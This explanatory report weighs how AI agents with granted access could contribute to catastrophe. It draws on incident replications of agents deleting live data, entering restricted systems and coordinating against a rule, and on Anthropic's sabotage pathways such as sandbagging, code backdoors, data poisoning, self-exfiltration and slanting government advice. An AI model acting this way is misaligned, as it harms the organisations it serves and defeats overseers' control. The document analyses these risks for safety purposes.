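Surveys do give rates, but usually as a share of organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) puts the share with such violations at 53%, based on a survey that a security vendor commissioned. A company whose agents exceeded their scope once in a million tasks would count the same as one whose agents did so every day.

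### How often agents repeat a known mistake

Wang and colleagues came closer to estimating a rate by recreating incidents offline. For the Replit deletion, they built a project whose tests shared the live database, and an otherwise identical version whose tests used a temporary one. Current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it. This supports the claim that the shared database caused the loss.

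Across 108 such replications, five models from four companies caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of runs without it. On a subset of 63 replications, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models.

These rates apply only when the hazard is present. To estimate harm per task, one would also need to know how often agents encounter such a hazard:

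P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(harm given the hazard).

If one task in 10,000 involved a similar hazard and agents failed to avoid it 25% of the time, they would do harm in one task in 40,000. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, because nobody has measured how common these hazards are.

### The worst losses

The largest single sum that Wang and colleagues mention is $441,000, which an agent transferred from a cryptocurrency wallet, apparently because an amount was in the wrong unit. Halamish and Tokarev list a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. PocketOS lost its production database for days, and an Amazon service was down for 13 hours. Criminals using agents have done more damage, in one case stealing over a terabyte of data from a company.

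These losses were serious for the people affected but far from catastrophic. That is only weak evidence about the worst case, since a disaster that happens once in twenty years would probably not show up in two years of reports. Some mistakes also seem to disappear as models improve. None of the five current models repeated the $441,000 transfer in the main tests, but a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did.

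### Access to systems that matter

The argument that authorised access could lead to catastrophe has four premises: agents have access to consequential systems, the same model acts in many places at once, small permitted actions can add up without anyone noticing, and some results cannot be undone. None of these requires a model to escape or anyone to build a weapon.

Agents already have consequential access in software development. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company uses the model for research, model training and security, sometimes without a human operator. Anthropic also believes that major governments and technology companies make substantial use of the model. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats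 with its bioweapon filters off*.

Operators of power stations and water systems have reasons to adopt AI more slowly. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the use of AI in computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions in these systems, and recommend human oversight and ways to fail safely. The guidance is voluntary, but operators have a strong reason to follow it because a mistake with a turbine can kill someone.

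The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades because organisations change slowly and demand more proof of reliability where errors are dangerous. They argue that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. They think people can stay in control by limiting AI systems' power through familiar methods such as audits, fail-safes and least privilege.

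This seems to describe a cautious industry well. It fits software companies less well, since PocketOS and Amazon both had agents that could delete live systems before anyone had shown that the agents could be trusted with them. Slow adoption also protects only against access that somebody decides to grant. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident in which an OpenAI agent entered a restricted part of Australia's Medicare statistics portal. In 14 of 15 runs, the models got in using a sign-in saved in the browser. An agency could therefore be exposed without having chosen to adopt agents.

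### One model in many places

A flaw in a popular model is present wherever people use it, unlike a careless engineer, who works for one company at a time. Different models also share flaws. In replications where the danger was acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test one, each of the five models did harm in 17% to 21% of runs.

However, agents that share a flaw won't necessarily fail together. The deletion at PocketOS required a powerful token in an unrelated file and a hosting company that deleted data immediately. Other companies have different files and hosts, so the same flaw would normally cause scattered accidents, and each company could recover while the rest carried on. For many losses to happen on the same day, a shared event such as a faulty model update or a sharp fall in the markets would have to trigger the flaw everywhere.

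Agents might also coordinate. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after some had found each other on a message board. To study how this coordination began, Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents on an isolated network and gave only half of them a key they needed to finish their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without the key posted requests for help, although nobody had told them to use the board. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none did. In a run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted. The prompt in that run also mentioned scoring, which may have made them try harder.

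No agent got its key this way, because none of the agents with keys opened the board. The agents were also all on one network, whereas agents at separate companies would first need somewhere to exchange messages. But the public internet has many such places. In AISI's test, for example, agents shared a GitHub login.

### Small actions that add up

Harm that requires many small steps gives people many chances to notice. If people have a 1% chance of catching each wrongful action, and the checks are independent, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 such actions. Anthropic reasons similarly when it argues that a handful of clear sabotage attempts would be enough for it to restrict or withdraw a model.

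The reasoning is weaker if every action is permitted and looks normal on its own. The chance of catching any one action could then be close to zero, and even thousands might raise no alarm. Human reviewers would have to judge the overall result, for example by asking why a research project keeps failing.

People also sometimes believe they are monitoring something when they aren't. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between its models and people hired to give feedback. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of what they flagged. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. People caused this failure, not an AI agent, but it shows that a company with a large safety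 staff can miss a gap in its monitoring for most of a year.

### Losses that people cannot undo

In the best-known cases, most of the lost data was recovered at least in part, including PocketOS's database. Companies that keep separate backups can survive a very bad deletion. However, leaked personal data can't be recalled, and a cryptocurrency payment usually can't be recovered unless the recipient returns it.

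Recovery also depends on how many customers need help at once. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell a single customer, PocketOS, whether its data was recoverable. If a thousand customers had lost their databases on the same weekend, the wait would presumably have been much longer, and those customers might have included hospitals or food suppliers.

A catastrophe would probably require all four premises to hold in the same deployment, and so far they mostly hold in different ones. The invoice agent can make irreversible payments, but only from one company's account. A model with millions of users mostly handles small, separate jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, judges that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of human control, though they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.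 The clearest exception may be the agents used inside AI companies, because they help build and test the models that everyone else will use.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, is the most developed analysis of this possibility. It defines sabotage as a model acting on its own initiative and using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe.

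The harm is therefore indirect. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, so that increase would also raise the expected harm by half.

The report describes eight pathways. "Sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability. The third column gives Anthropic's view of how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be.

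| Pathway | What the model would do | Frequency and difficulty | Is given access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Do slightly worse work across much safety research | High, low | Yes |
| Targeted sabotage | Tamper with a few important safety experiments or systems | Low, high | Yes |
| Code backdoors | Leave weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low, high | Yes |
| Poisoned training data | Give later models harmful goals through the data it prepares | Moderate, moderate | Yes |
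| Self-exfiltration | Copy a model to an outside server and run it there | Low, high | No |
| Rogue internal deployment | Run a copy on the company's machines without normal safeguards | Moderate, high | No |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Do similar things at another company | Varied | Mostly |
| Decision sabotage in governments | Influence important decisions through the information it provides | High, moderate | Yes |

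Self-exfiltration is a form of escape. A rogue internal deployment stays inside the company, but the model would still have to get around the safeguards that normally apply to it. The other six pathways can work entirely through access that people have granted.

With diffuse sandbagging, for example, a model could suggest unpromising experiments or write slow code a little more often than expected for its ability. No single case would matter much. In February, Anthropic thought this was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in every critical stage of research. It expected that protection to weaken as it automated more of the work.

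### Decision sabotage in governments

A model can affect government decisions without being allowed to make them. Suppose officials in several ministries use the same model to summarise evidence on a proposed law that would restrict AI. If the model regularly plays down the evidence for the law, ministers may reject the proposal even though no official lied to them. The model would need only documents to read and people who rely on its summaries.

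Anthropic believes governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers. It still considers the risk low, mainly because it has found no sign that Opus 4.6 has goals that would lead the model to do this consistently. It also expects governments to adopt the technology cautiously, and thinks officials would have a fair chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable advice.

These reasons are not equally strong. Ministers usually hear from lobbyists, opposition parties and their own experts, so one slanted summary is unlikely to settle a major question. But Anthropic knows little about how governments use its models, and it ran only a few very light tests of how the model behaves in that role. If several advisers used the same model to prepare their advice, a minister would also have fewer independent sources than he thought.

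### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined an unredacted version of the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It fully accepts Anthropic's conclusions on five of the eight pathways. It mostly accepts the conclusions on the other three (diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and decision sabotage), although it found significant problems with the analysis of those pathways.

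METR's first major objection was that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial tests without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. The second was that Anthropic's assessment had missed misaligned behaviour, such as cheating, that METR had seen, so METR suspected there might be more. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from such an assessment.

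METR also objected that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomy was a small survey of its employees, which METR doubted would reliably reveal dangerous new abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident in the low rating if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A company that uses a model only internally would not have this evidence from public use.

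METR was more critical of a separate part of Anthropic's February risk report, which covers the danger that AI could automate research and speed it up too much. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the section does not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

### Why Anthropic's rating rose

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first assessment of this kind, had also put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". That model was better at getting around restrictions, and Anthropic used it more autonomously. Anthropic said that limits on the model's access were not enough to rule out any of the six pathways it considered.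 It left out the two pathways that concern other organisations, because few outsiders could use the model.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The Next Web reports that the company cited recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior staff disagreed about the change, according to a Claude model Anthropic asked to review the draft. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company was not slowing development broadly.

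The change shows that the incidents made Anthropic less sure of its own reasoning, but not how much the risk grew, because neither word stands for a probability. Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the new rating but not with all of the reasoning. He doubts that ruling out eight pathways is much evidence about dangers nobody has listed. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice sabotage, since it did not discover that its test agents had attacked real organisations until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

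He also objects that the August analysis leaves out honest mistakes. The February report had included innocent errors in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, but the April update excluded them too. This matters because nearly all the real harm that Wang and colleagues recorded came from agents that missed an ordinary hazard while doing their jobs. An agent could ruin a safety experiment in the same way, and the developer might trust the false result as much as a deliberately falsified one. If someone checks, an honest mistake is probably easier to find, because nobody is trying to hide it.

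### Compared with escape and weapons

The table compares the three routes to catastrophe. It is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured them on a common scale.

| | Authorised access | Escape | Chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Few, because people have already granted the access | Containment, network controls and security staff | Model safeguards, then materials, equipment and practical skill |
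| Visibility | Each action may look like normal work | Getting out usually takes some highly suspicious actions | Preparations may be hidden, but an attack eventually becomes obvious |
| Speed | Seconds for a deletion, probably months or years for a catastrophe | Potentially hours or days for an attack on other systems | Long preparation, then possibly rapid harm |
| Reversibility | Often good for data, poor for leaked secrets and some decisions | Poor if copies keep running elsewhere | Deaths are permanent |

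Anthropic thinks a model that had copied itself outside its developer's systems would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than one using most other pathways. The copy would need computers and money, and it might shut down if it ran out of money or had a technical fault. A model that stays inside a developer already has computers and money, along with access to research on its successors. Thezvi, however, sees no reason to assume that the escape of Anthropic's strongest internal model would do limited harm.

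Weapons offer a more direct route to mass death. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the same rating it gave sabotage. It rated the risk from novel weapons higher, as "low" with substantial uncertainty. After discovering the gap in its filters, it revised its February assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low". This revision is separate from the change in its misalignment rating.

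A person who wants to build a weapon needs materials and a place to work, so governments can intervene even if a model's safeguards fail. With authorised access, often only the organisation that granted it can notice a problem. That organisation usually has more time to intervene, because a catastrophe through sabotaged research or bad advice would take many steps, and it can withdraw the access at any point. But it has to find a reason to do so while the agent appears to be doing useful work.
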